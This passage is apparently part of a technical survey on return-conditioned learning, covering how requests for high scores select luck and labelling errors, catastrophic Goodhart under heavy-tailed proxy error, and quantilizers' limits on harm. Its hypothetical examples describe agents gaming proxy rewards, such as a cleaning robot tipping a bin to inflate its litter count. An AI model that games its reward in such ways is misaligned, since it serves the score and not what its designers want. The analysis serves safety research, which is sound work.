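Xu and colleagues' Robust Decision Transformer has the same limit. It randomly drops parts of its internal representation of the data, so that it relies less on any single input. It also gives less weight to actions and rewards that it predicts badly, and midway through training it begins to replace outliers among them with its own predictions. The weighting and replacement catch errors that disagree with the rest of the data, but if the grader makes the same mistake every time, the model will learn to predict that mistake.

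Xu and colleagues also tested the Decision Transformer without the return input. The kitchen tasks depended less on that input than the walking and running robots did. They attribute this to the rarity of rewards in the kitchen, which means the return gives little information about which action to take, so the model relies on its history instead. The robot result also qualifies the experiments of Li and colleagues, because the return did contribute on the same kind of recordings.

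### Improvement by cancelling individual errors

A model can also surpass its demonstrators without reward labels. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next character in records of online chess games. They drew on about a billion games and limited each model's training data to players up to a certain rating. The training text did not include the ratings. It did include each game's result, but only after the last move, so the models could not use it to choose moves.

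The improvement depends on how the program picks a move from the model's predictions. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with the probability the model assigns to a human playing it. At a temperature close to 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealized setting, a perfect imitator cannot do this at a temperature of 1. If k experts contribute equally to the data, the imitator's expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest:

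$$r(\text{imitator}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(\text{expert}_i) \;\le\; \max_i \, r(\text{expert}_i)$$

Sampling at a low temperature turns the average of the players' choices into something like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position the players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose among six bad moves, each 10% of the time. An ordinary imitator also plays the best move 40% of the time. A model that always picks the most common move plays the best one every time, because the players' mistakes are spread across six moves and no single mistake is as common as the best move.

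The gain was concentrated in a few positions. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points in some positions, but the average across all the positions that Zhang and colleagues analysed rose only from 37.8% to 39.95%. The share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the data with the higher rating limit. If most players make the same mistake, a majority vote preserves it. In the example, if 60% of the moves fall into a single trap, the ordinary imitator falls into it 60% of the time and the low-temperature model does so every time.

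A similar effect may have helped the robots. The Decision Transformer is trained to minimise average squared error, so it learns to output the mean of the actions recorded in similar circumstances. Random variations around a good action cancel in that mean. Li and colleagues produced 100 of the 110 recordings for each robot-arm task by adding random noise to a competent script. On the door-opening task, the Decision Transformer succeeded in every test run with all four sets of rewards, while behaviour cloning succeeded in 81% of runs.

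This kind of averaging needs no labels, but it needs a shared standard. Nearly all chess players are trying to win, and a rating measures how well they do it, so the most common move is a good guess at what the players were aiming for. In the delivery company's recordings, the most common route is the main road, so a low-temperature model would always take it, whether the manager wants speed or quiet. Following the majority is an improvement only if the drivers and the manager agree on what a good delivery is.

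The vote does not create new expertise either. Zhang and colleagues stress that their models remove errors and show no sign of finding solutions that a human expert could not. The designer still chooses what to value, by deciding whose behaviour to record.

### Values that the score leaves out

Demonstrations can also convey values that nobody thought to include in the score. If people tidy a room without breaking its vases, breaking a vase is very unlikely under the behaviour policy. Return conditioning only reweights recorded behaviour, so the model should leave the vases alone even if the score counts only how fast the room becomes tidy. A reward maximizer that learns by trial and error isn't limited to recorded behaviour, so it will break a vase if that saves a second.

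The same reasoning applies to behaviour that exploits the score. If no recorded cleaner tipped over a bin, a high score for bin-tipping does no harm, because no recording received that score. This is an advantage because designers don't have to foresee every bad action and attach a penalty to it. Li and colleagues point to a related benefit in medicine, where a system might learn to avoid harming patients without anyone first recording examples of harm.

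Researchers tested pessimistic methods on 16 simulated safety tasks. They deleted every recorded step that had incurred a safety cost and trained on the rest without any other safety measure. One method, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, and a similar method, PSPI, did so on six. Removing bad behaviour from the data helped on some tasks but did not guarantee that the trained policy would avoid it. The deletion also required a label, because somebody had to define which steps were unsafe.

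An action can be missing from the recordings for different reasons. People may have avoided the vases because they valued them, or there may have been no vases in the rooms where they worked. In the second case, a model that encounters a vase has to generalize from recordings that contain no evidence that it should be careful. A method that treats unusual actions as noise can also remove rare but valuable behaviour. If one driver in 100 stops to help an injured cyclist, the method will remove that stop along with the mistakes.

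The argument is weakest when the demonstrators share a fault, because demonstrations convey bad habits as well as good ones. Li and colleagues warn that offline methods can pick up racial and gender biases from their data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not easily correct them. If all 100 of the company's drivers had cut across the lawns, the manager who wanted no complaints could have marked every delivery as bad, but the data would have contained no good delivery to request.

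## What a request for a high score selects: skill, luck and labelling errors

A delivery can earn a high speed score because the driver chose a good route, because every traffic light was green, or because someone wrote down the wrong time. A request for fast deliveries selects recordings of all three. Return conditioning uses only how often each label followed each action, so a lucky or mislabelled delivery counts as much as a skilful one.

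### Luck that a model cannot repeat

Suppose the recordings contain two options. One always pays 5. The other is a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. Nobody earned 10 without gambling, so for a request for 10 Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(\text{gamble} \mid 10) = \frac{\beta(\text{gamble}) \times 0.2}{\beta(\text{gamble}) \times 0.2 + \beta(\text{safe}) \times 0} = 1$$

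The model always gambles and earns 2 on average, no matter how rarely the demonstrators gambled. If the demonstrators chose each option half the time, they averaged 3.5, so asking for the best recorded return makes the model do worse than the people it learned from.

Russo (2026) explains in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that conditioning on success selects both good actions and lucky draws from the environment, but the trained model can imitate only the actions. Russo also proves that exact conditioning on a yes-or-no outcome never makes that outcome less likely. In the example, the chance of earning 10 rises from 10% to 20%, but the average falls because earning 10 is a different goal from earning as much as possible on average. Somebody who needs 10 for a train ticket and has no use for 5 should gamble. Russo warns that applying a pass mark to returns can increase the improvement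 but may misalign the model with the true objective.

Requesting 5 would solve the problem here, but sometimes no request does. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added for illustration, there are two actions. The good one gives a return of 1 nine times in ten and the bad one does so one time in ten, but the demonstrators choose the good one only one time in ten. Each action therefore produces half of the successes, so a model asked for 1 takes each action half the time. Its average return is 0.5, which is better than the demonstrators' 0.18 but far below the 0.9 from always taking the good action. The only other return in the data is 0, and requesting it gives a lower average.

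The size of such gains follows a simple rule. For a single decision, Russo's result says that

$$\frac{\text{new success rate} - \text{old success rate}}{\text{old success rate}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(a)]}{\left(\operatorname{E}_a[Q(a)]\right)^2}$$

where Q(a) is the success rate of action a, and the variance and average are over the demonstrators' choices. If their actions differ little in success rate, conditioning changes little. Russo gives the case of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the demonstrators choose equally between them, conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, although always taking the better action would give 50.5%.

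Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested the problem on 100,000 steps of random play in a game with three actions. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average, but one of them pays 1 half the time and averages −2.5. Of the runs that earned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took this gamble. A request for 1 therefore yields

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

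More data does not help, because the runs that match the requested return exclude every run in which the gamble lost. Even with its best target return, the Decision Transformer averaged a return of −0.02. CQL, which estimates the average return of each action, found the safe action and got a return of 1.

This weakness is hard to see in common tests such as simulated walking robots and Atari games, because they are nearly deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation almost always has the same result. Paster and colleagues point out that conversations and driving are less predictable.

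### When a request is safe

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, return conditioning comes close to the requested return under three conditions. From every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the recorded runs must earn the requested return. At each step, the probability that an action has anything other than its usual result must be at most ε. And the target must fall by each reward received, as it does in the standard procedure. Then

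$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return achieved} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where H is the number of steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. If ε is 0, the gap disappears, and a request for the best attainable return produces an optimal policy. The starting situation may still vary at random.

The term 1/α makes it risky to request a rare return. In a ten-step task where one action in 1,000 has an unexpected result, the model falls short of the requested return by at most 0.4 if half of the runs earned that return. If only one run in 100 earned it, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because no return can exceed 10. When so few runs succeed, most of the successes may be due to luck.

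Rare returns also require a lot of data, even when the environment involves no luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the model favors the better first action only if the user requests an extremely rare return. For a task of H steps, learning this takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded runs, or about 100,000 for ten steps. Methods that estimate values step by step don't need this many runs because they can combine good parts of different ones.

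### Conditioning on what the agent controls

The main fix is to remove luck from the labels. Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no information about how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. A return of 10 doesn't meet this condition, because it shows that the gamble paid off. The decision to gamble does meet it, as does the average return of everyone who gambled.

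Their method, ESPER, relabels the recordings accordingly. One network sorts the runs into clusters, and its training favours clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help predict the environment's response. ESPER then labels each run with its cluster's average return and trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on the new labels. In the opening example, each gamble would get the label 2, including those that returned 10, and each safe choice would keep its 5. Requesting the highest label would then select the safe choice.

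ESPER earned the full 1 in the gambling game. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, it won 81% of games, compared with 70% for CQL and 57% for the Decision Transformer. Training on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them did not improve the Decision Transformer.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that ESPER handles random changes of situation but not random rewards. They add that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, and the model then mixes them. Their method, like Xie and colleagues', conditions on a learned summary of the future and picks the summary with the highest predicted return. But it constrains the summary to contain no information about future rewards or situations beyond what the history and current action provide. In their example, the method would choose a certain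 reward of 10 over a 1% chance of 100.

A high return may also reflect just the luck of facing a weak opponent, as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes. An earlier method addresses this by conditioning on the return expected against the strongest possible opponent, but its estimates are accurate only if the game itself has no randomness.

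None of these repairs needs more labels from the designer, but they reintroduce estimates of expected return. ESPER can fail in environments that a model cannot learn to predict.

This kind of luck matters less when a language model writes text, because each word it chooses is added to the text. Russo uses this as an example of a deterministic environment. But the person or program that grades the text can still make mistakes.

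### Labels that overstate the value

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, separate the proxy reward U into the true value V and an error X:

$$U = V + X$$

The title of Kwa and colleagues' paper refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. A high score U can come from high value V, a large error X, or some of each. They write that too much variance in the error can "redirect" optimization pressure from V to X.

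Normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, give exact numbers. Suppose value and error are independent and both average 0. Among behaviours with the label u, the average value is

$$\operatorname{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}$$

where the two σ² terms are the variances of value and error. If the variances are equal, a request for 4 yields 2 of value and 2 of error on average. If the error variance is four times larger, the same request yields 0.8 of value and 3.2 of error. The user sees a label of 4 in both cases.

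The error's effect on new runs depends on its source. If a supervisor gives high marks whenever the cleaning robot's log is long, the model can learn to produce long logs, and its new runs will again score about 4. If the supervisor was merely in a good mood on some days, the model cannot reproduce the mood, and new runs will score about 2. The true value is 2 in both cases, but the new scores reveal the shortfall only in the second.

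More grading can reduce independent errors. If four supervisors mark each run separately, averaging their marks cuts the error variance from 4 to 1, and a request for a score of 4 then obtains a value of 2 instead of 0.8. Averaging does not reduce an error that all four share.

When the errors are normally distributed, requesting a higher score still yields more value. A request for 8 yields twice as much as a request for 4, provided the recordings contain such labels. Whether higher requests also yield more value with other kinds of error depends on how common extreme errors are.

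### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme results become rare. A normal distribution has a light tail, so an error of 8 standard deviations is about 50 billion times rarer than one of 4. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extremes stay fairly common. For example, if the chance of an error exceeding x falls as 1/x³, an error larger than 2x is only eight times rarer than one larger than x. Formally, a tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

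Kwa and colleagues study how the average value of behaviour selected for a proxy reward of at least t changes as t rises. Such selection resembles asking for the top bin of returns. They prove two results, both assuming that value and error are independent.

Their Theorem 5 concerns heavy-tailed error. It requires the value to have a finite average and a tail lighter than the error's by a factor of more than t. The error must also be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that when the sum of two errors is extreme, one of them almost always accounts for it. Then

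$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \operatorname{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \operatorname{E}[V]$$

The expected value falls back to the unconditioned average, as if nobody had selected anything. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Theorem 6 covers error with a sufficiently light tail, where the chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of exceeding t. If the value has a finite average and no upper limit, then

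$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \operatorname{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \infty$$

The proofs depend on how much a little extra value raises a behaviour's chance of passing the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and two behaviours are worth 2 and 0, so they need errors of at least 8 and 10 to pass. With standard normal error, the better behaviour is about 80 million times as likely to pass. With the 1/x³ tail, it is only about twice as likely, and at a threshold of 100 it is only 6% more likely. So when error is heavy-tailed, good and bad behaviour become almost equally likely to pass as the threshold rises.

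Kwa and colleagues prove Theorem 5 by splitting the possible values into four ranges. Values around the average all pass the threshold t about equally often because the tail of the error is so flat, so selection leaves their proportions unchanged. Very low values are rare to begin with. Moderately high values also need a moderately large error to pass, and that combination is far less likely than a single enormous error. Values near t need little error to pass, but they are too rare to matter because the value has a lighter tail than the error.

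For any level c, the proof of Theorem 6 compares behaviours worth less than c with behaviours worth more than c + 1. The worse group needs at least one more unit of error to be selected, which becomes so unlikely as t rises that the group's share of the selected behaviours shrinks to zero. Since this holds for every c, the average value of the selected behaviours grows without limit.

Real scales often have a maximum, such as full marks. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Whether or Where?* for best-of-N selection, in which a program generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Raising N corresponds to raising t.

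| Error | Average true value as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (falls by a constant factor per point) | Rises to a plateau below the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | Returns to the average of all answers |
| Normal, but with the largest variance on bad answers | Can end below the average of all answers |

The first three rows assume independent error. When the error is heavy-tailed, the value usually rises before it falls, so moderate selection can still help. Kwa and colleagues simulated selection from up to 65,536 samples. In five of six cases with heavy-tailed, finite-variance error, the value began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 samples. Requesting the highest return in a dataset of thousands of recordings is at least as strong a selection as that.

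The decline can also come too late for a test to detect. With one mildly heavy-tailed error, Gui and colleagues found the value still rising at N = 512, although by their theory it must eventually fall. Selecting the best of N mainly tests the top 1/N of the scores, so good results at one level of selection do not guarantee good results at a higher one.

### Errors that depend on the behaviour

Kwa and colleagues doubt that value and error are independent in practice. In earlier experiments, optimizing small reward models (networks trained to predict human judgements) eventually lowered true quality. Light-tailed, independent error should not cause such a decline, yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. They favour the explanation that value and error are linked, so that features that push a score too high also make the behaviour worse.

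Even if errors average 0 at every level of value and have a light tail, requesting ever higher scores can stop raising the average value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a grader scores mediocre behaviour noisily and everything else perfectly. Value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and errors occur only where value is between −1 and 1. Nearly all extremely high scores then go to mediocre behaviour. Kwa and colleagues say the average value approaches 0 as the requested score rises. The limit should be 1, the top of the noisy range, because normally distributed error still favours the best of the mediocre behaviours.

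The outcome is worse if the grader is least reliable about bad behaviour. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses right and wrong answers whose scores follow normal distributions. It shows that if the scores of wrong answers vary more than those of right answers, strong enough selection almost always picks a wrong answer, even if right answers score higher on average.

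Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed. Right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score 2, right ones are twice as common as wrong ones. Among answers that score 6, wrong ones are about 1,500 times as common as right ones. A request for 2 would therefore work fairly well, while a request for 6 would fail almost every time.

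This pattern is plausible wherever behaviour can exploit a score. A count of litter is roughly accurate for a robot that cleans normally, but it can be wrong by any amount for one that tips over the bin, so the largest errors occur where the true value is low.

### Measurements on reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), and Starling also scored 16,000 passages written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores for the Llama passages. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

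Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they also ran a search that altered tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama would almost never generate it. They found no sign of the enormous scores that catastrophic Goodhart requires, but could not search all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

These measurements cover only the score. A light-tailed score suggests that the error is also light-tailed but does not prove it, and we cannot tell from it whether error and value are independent. Kwa and colleagues also expect that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed, because many real-world quantities, such as financial returns, are.

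*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) put scores on a scale from 0 to 1, then estimated the tail separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each. It found tails from light to heavy, but "heavy" there means that many responses score close to the maximum. Scores on such a scale cannot have a heavy tail in the sense of Theorem 5, so this finding is compatible with the earlier one.

Gui and colleagues instead compared scores with true correctness. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. The top eighth of answers by score were correct more often than the average answer in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task. All six failures were in code generation. In one of them, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random. The reward model in that case was a Starling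 model of the same size as the one whose scores had looked light-tailed.

The spread of the top scores did not predict where selection would go wrong. It scored 0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correctness of the top-scoring answers was a much better predictor, at 0.98, as was a general measure of how well the model ranks right answers above wrong ones, at 0.97. Both of these measures require a set of answers whose true quality is known, so a designer who has only the proxy reward can't use them without first finding a more reliable way to judge at least some of the behaviour.

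## How far conditioning can move behaviour away from the demonstrations

A wrong label does more harm when a method selects more strongly for high scores. A reward maximizer can end up producing a single overrated behaviour and nothing else. Under ideal conditions, return conditioning has an exact limit on how much more common it can make any behaviour. That limit is the main reason to think conditioning is safer than maximization when the proxy reward is flawed.

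### The limit on a request for the top tenth

Suppose a company has 1,000 recorded shifts of its cleaning robot, each labelled with the number of pieces of litter the robot logged. In 900 shifts the robot collected 5 pieces, and in 98 it collected 8. In the other 2 it tipped over the bin and collected the same litter again, for a count of 20. A method that maximizes the count will tip the bin on every shift. A model conditioned on the top 10% of shifts imitates 100 recordings, 2 of which involve tipping, so it tips the bin on 2% of its shifts.

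The recorded rate was 0.2%, so the request made bin-tipping ten times as common, and it can't make any behaviour more than ten times as common. Write p(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ among the demonstrations, R(τ) for its return, and t for the score that separates the top fraction q from the rest. Conditioning on a return of at least t gives

$$\pi(\tau) = \begin{cases} p(\tau)/q & \text{if } R(\tau) \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

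Every trajectory in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and the others disappear. The KL divergence, which measures in nats how far one probability distribution has moved from another, is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{p(\tau)} = \log\frac{1}{q}$$

or 2.3 nats for the top 10%. The same step limits harm. For any harm h(τ) that is never negative,

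$$\operatorname{E}_\pi[h] = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{R(\tau) \ge t} p(\tau)\,h(\tau) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\operatorname{E}_p[h]$$

If the recorded robots caused an average of €3 of damage per shift, a model asked for the top 10% of shifts by litter count will cause at most €30 per shift on average. This limit holds even though the litter count ignores damage, and nobody has to define the harm.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this rule in 2015 and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. At q = 1 it is plain imitation, and as q approaches 0 it picks the best-scoring action that the demonstrators ever took, as Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*

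Taylor also proved that if no behaviour may become more than 1/q times as likely as in the demonstrations, the highest proxy reward comes from raising the top-scoring behaviours to that limit and dropping the rest. A rule that exceeds the limit for even one action loses the guarantee, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action. *When to use quantilization* applies this to methods that maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. These methods tend to settle on a single action, and when actions are continuous their possible loss is unbounded.

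*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a related case, in which the reward sensor can give false readings and the agent chooses at random among situations whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose 100 situations have an observed reward of at least 0.8, but in 4 of them the sensor is wrong and the true reward is 0. The agent's average true reward is then at least 0.96 × 0.8, or about 0.77. An agent that maximizes observed reward may settle in one of those 4 situations and get a true reward of 0.

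These guarantees limit harm only relative to the demonstrations. If one recorded shift in 1,000 starts a fire that costs €1 million, the average harm is €1,000 per shift, and the limit for the top 10% is €10,000. The guarantees also do not protect benefits that the score leaves out. A robot that stops work to warn people about a gas leak collects little litter, so a request for the top 10% removes such shifts. Carey proves that if the score can leave out benefits of any size, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

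*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes from the 1/q limit that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the same extent that it is more powerful. A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not start from human behaviour. The post also objects to the amount of computation, because the obvious way to sample from the top 1% is to generate about 100 outputs and keep the best. Return conditioning mostly avoids this extra computation, since the model has learned from labelled recordings and can respond to the request directly.

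### Three ways to request a high score

The discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* distinguishes a satisficer, a quantilizer and an optimizer. With return conditioning, the satisficer corresponds to requesting a fixed return, the quantilizer to requesting a percentile, and the optimizer to drawing the target at random with a strong preference for high returns.

Asked for exactly 8, the robot imitates the 98 honest shifts with that count and never tips the bin, but asked for exactly 20, it tips the bin every time. Conditioning on a fixed return R can make a behaviour at most 1/P(R) times as likely as it was in the demonstrations, where P(R) is the share of recordings with that return. This limit is about 10 for a return of 8, which is fairly common, and 500 for a return of 20. A fixed request therefore keeps the limit low only if the demonstrators often reached that return.

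A satisficer, which only has to reach a certain score, might do so by building a maximizer. MIRI answers this objection for quantilizers by pointing out that building a maximizer would be bizarre under the base distribution. The same answer works for conditioning on a fixed return, because the conditioned model still samples from recorded behaviour.

The exponential method draws a target return with probability proportional to

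$$P(R)\,e^{R/\lambda}$$

and then conditions on it. The constant λ sets the strength of the preference: each additional λ points multiplies the weight by e, or about 2.7. The table applies all three methods to the 1,000 shifts. The last column assumes that tipping the bin brings a count of 50 instead of 20.

| Request | Bin-tipping, if it counts as 20 | Bin-tipping, if it counts as 50 |
|---|---|---|
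| None (imitation) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Exactly 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Top 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Exponential, λ = 10 | 0.9% | 15% |
| Exponential, λ = 5 | 3.6% | 94% |
| Exponential, λ = 3 | 20% | almost 100% |
| Exponential, λ = 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Top 0.2%, or maximization | 100% | 100% |

A percentile depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of the error makes no difference once bin-tipping ranks first. Under exponential weighting, a larger error makes bin-tipping more probable, so that method is riskier when errors are heavy-tailed.

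Lee and colleagues drew targets for their Atari agent in this way. They set κ to 10, which gives the top of the range about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the weight of the bottom, so the weighting can make no return more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was before. Asking for the top 0.005% of returns has about the same limit. They needed a strong preference for high returns because their data came from every stage of another agent's training, and imitating that mixture alone was unlikely to produce expert play consistently.

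### Exponential weighting and penalized maximization

Exponential weighting gives the same result as a standard form of reinforcement learning. Developers who fine-tune language models often maximize reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$J(\pi) = \operatorname{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that without the KL penalty, a model maximises the objective by producing only the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfectly accurate and users want variety.

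The proof that the two methods agree takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version for whole trajectories. Define the exponentially weighted distribution as

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$R(\tau) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{p(\tau)} + \lambda \log Z$$

Substituting this for the reward in J makes the terms in p cancel, which leaves

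$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals 0 only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest when π = π\*.

Drawing a target return and then conditioning on it produces this same distribution. The target R has probability proportional to P(R) times the exponential weight, and a trajectory τ with that return then has probability p(τ)/P(R). The P(R) terms cancel, so the trajectory's overall probability is proportional to p(τ) times the weight. Lee and colleagues draw a new target at every step, but in a deterministic environment the factors from each step multiply to the same weight for the whole trajectory.

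Two companies could therefore start with the same recordings and reward, one using conditioning and the other penalized reinforcement learning, and end up with systems that behave the same way and are equally vulnerable to flaws in the reward. This means a designer can't assume a system is safe just because its training never explicitly maximized anything. Korbak and colleagues conclude that penalized reinforcement learning works more because of the penalty than because of the maximization.

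Kolb's *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a research proposal, connects percentiles, exponential weighting and maximization in one formula. Each trajectory gets the weight

$$w(\tau) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{R(\tau) - b}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where b is a threshold and α controls how sharp it is. As α shrinks to 0, the weight becomes 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, which gives a quantilizer. If b instead becomes very large, the weights become proportional to the exponential ones, with α in the role of λ. Shrinking α after that gives pure maximization.

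In the robot example, Kolb's formula with b = 8 and α = 1 leads to bin-tipping on 2.1% of shifts, whereas exponential weighting with λ = 1 leads to it on almost all of them. This is because Kolb's formula caps weights at 1, so a count of 20 gets at most twice the weight of a count of 8.

A small KL divergence does not provide the same protection as the 1/q limit. With λ = 3, the exponential method moves behaviour only 0.8 nats from the demonstrations but tips the bin on 20% of shifts. Requesting the top 10% moves behaviour 2.3 nats and tips the bin on 2% of shifts. KL divergence is an average over all behaviour, so it can stay small even when a rare behaviour becomes 100 times as common, whereas the quantilizer's limit applies to each trajectory separately.

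### Conditions that break the limit

The 1/q limit assumes that the agent fully controls what happens. Suppose about 10% of a company's recorded deliveries were fast, almost all of them when the road happened to be clear. In about 90% of deliveries, a traffic jam formed after the van had set off, and the only way to be fast was to drive along the pavement. Drivers did this in one jam out of 1,000, or 0.09% of all deliveries. The 1/q limit, here tenfold, would allow 0.9%.

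A model asked for a fast delivery moves much further than that from the demonstrations. Every recorded delivery that meets a jam and is still fast uses the pavement, so by Bayes' rule the model takes the pavement with probability 1 when it meets a jam. It does so in 90% of its deliveries, a thousandfold increase. The model cannot choose a clear road, so it uses the only other recorded way to be fast. Kolb warns that in such environments the trajectories no longer follow the conditioned distribution.

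The company could instead request the top 10% of what is achievable from each situation. In a jam, the probability of choosing the pavement would then rise only from 0.1% to 1%. But the tenfold limit now applies to each decision separately, so over three decisions the probability of a sequence of actions can rise by a factor of 1,000. Suppose a security robot leaves a door unlocked on 10% of mornings and, independently, an alarm switched off on 10% of evenings. Both omissions save time, and burglars get in only when both happen on the same day, which is 1% of the time. If the robot requests the fastest 10% at each decision, both can happen every day, and the harm rises a hundredfold.

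MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to tasks with many decisions by assuming that the harms from separate decisions are independent. If the total harm is the sum of these harms, and each grows at most tenfold, so does the total. The burglary violates this assumption because neither omission does harm alone.

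The limit also holds only if the model of the demonstrators is exact. Carey points out that a learned quantilizer is trained only on samples of their behaviour, so it approximates the distribution it should follow. A request for the top 10% can multiply the network's own probabilities by up to ten, so if the network gives a 1% chance to an action that nobody ever took, the request could raise it to 10%.

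A more basic problem is that a model that outputs one average action can take actions that appear nowhere in the recordings. If half of the drivers steer left around a parked car and half steer right, the average is to drive straight into it. The standard Decision Transformer for robots outputs such averages, and the 1/q limit does not cover actions absent from the recordings.

Requests above every recorded return fall outside the guarantee too, because no recordings match them and 1/q has no finite value.

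### Models that do not deliver the requested return

Requesting a modest return limits the pressure only if the model achieves a return close to the one requested. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang tested this on nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots. They requested returns across the whole range in steps of 100, ran each model 30 times per request, and compared the achieved scores with the requested ones. In the table, a miss is the root-mean-square difference between the two, in points on the usual scale where 100 is expert behaviour.

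| Model | Average miss | Average score in the standard performance test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 76.2 |
| QT | 34.2 | 89.8 |
| QCS | 32.8 | 90.3 |
| Q-Align DT | 9.0 | 95.2 |

QT and QCS add value estimates to return conditioning and train the model to choose actions with high estimates. They score well, but they tend to choose high-value actions whatever score the user requests. A user who asks for a moderate score to avoid exploiting the reward may get one close to the maximum anyway.

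Yang and Zhang's model, Q-Align DT, also uses value estimates. During training, the program slightly changes the requested return and penalizes the model if the estimated value of its chosen action moves in the opposite direction. The resulting model gives users much more control. Lower requests made a running robot move more slowly, and the model could match target speeds it had not trained for, with the requested return as the only control. On the speed-matching test, it averaged a return of −142.3, compared with −764.6 for the Decision Transformer (higher is better).

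The same training makes extreme requests more dangerous if the value estimates are wrong. Yang and Zhang prove that, as the requested return R grows without limit, the model's choice becomes

$$\lim_{R \to \infty} \pi(s, R) = \arg\max_{a} Q(s, a)$$

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s. The proof assumes that the data cover all possible actions. Yang and Zhang present the result as a strength because it keeps the model from behaving erratically when the request is unrealistic. It also means that a user can turn the model into an explicit maximizer by typing in a large enough number.

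### Repeated rounds of acting and retraining

A model that learns from fixed recordings can't improve far beyond the best of them. Developers can overcome this limit by letting the model act, adding the new runs to its training data, and training it again. *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) does this by conditioning the model on a high return, then relabelling each new run with the return it actually achieved before retraining. Without the relabelling, performance soon stopped improving.

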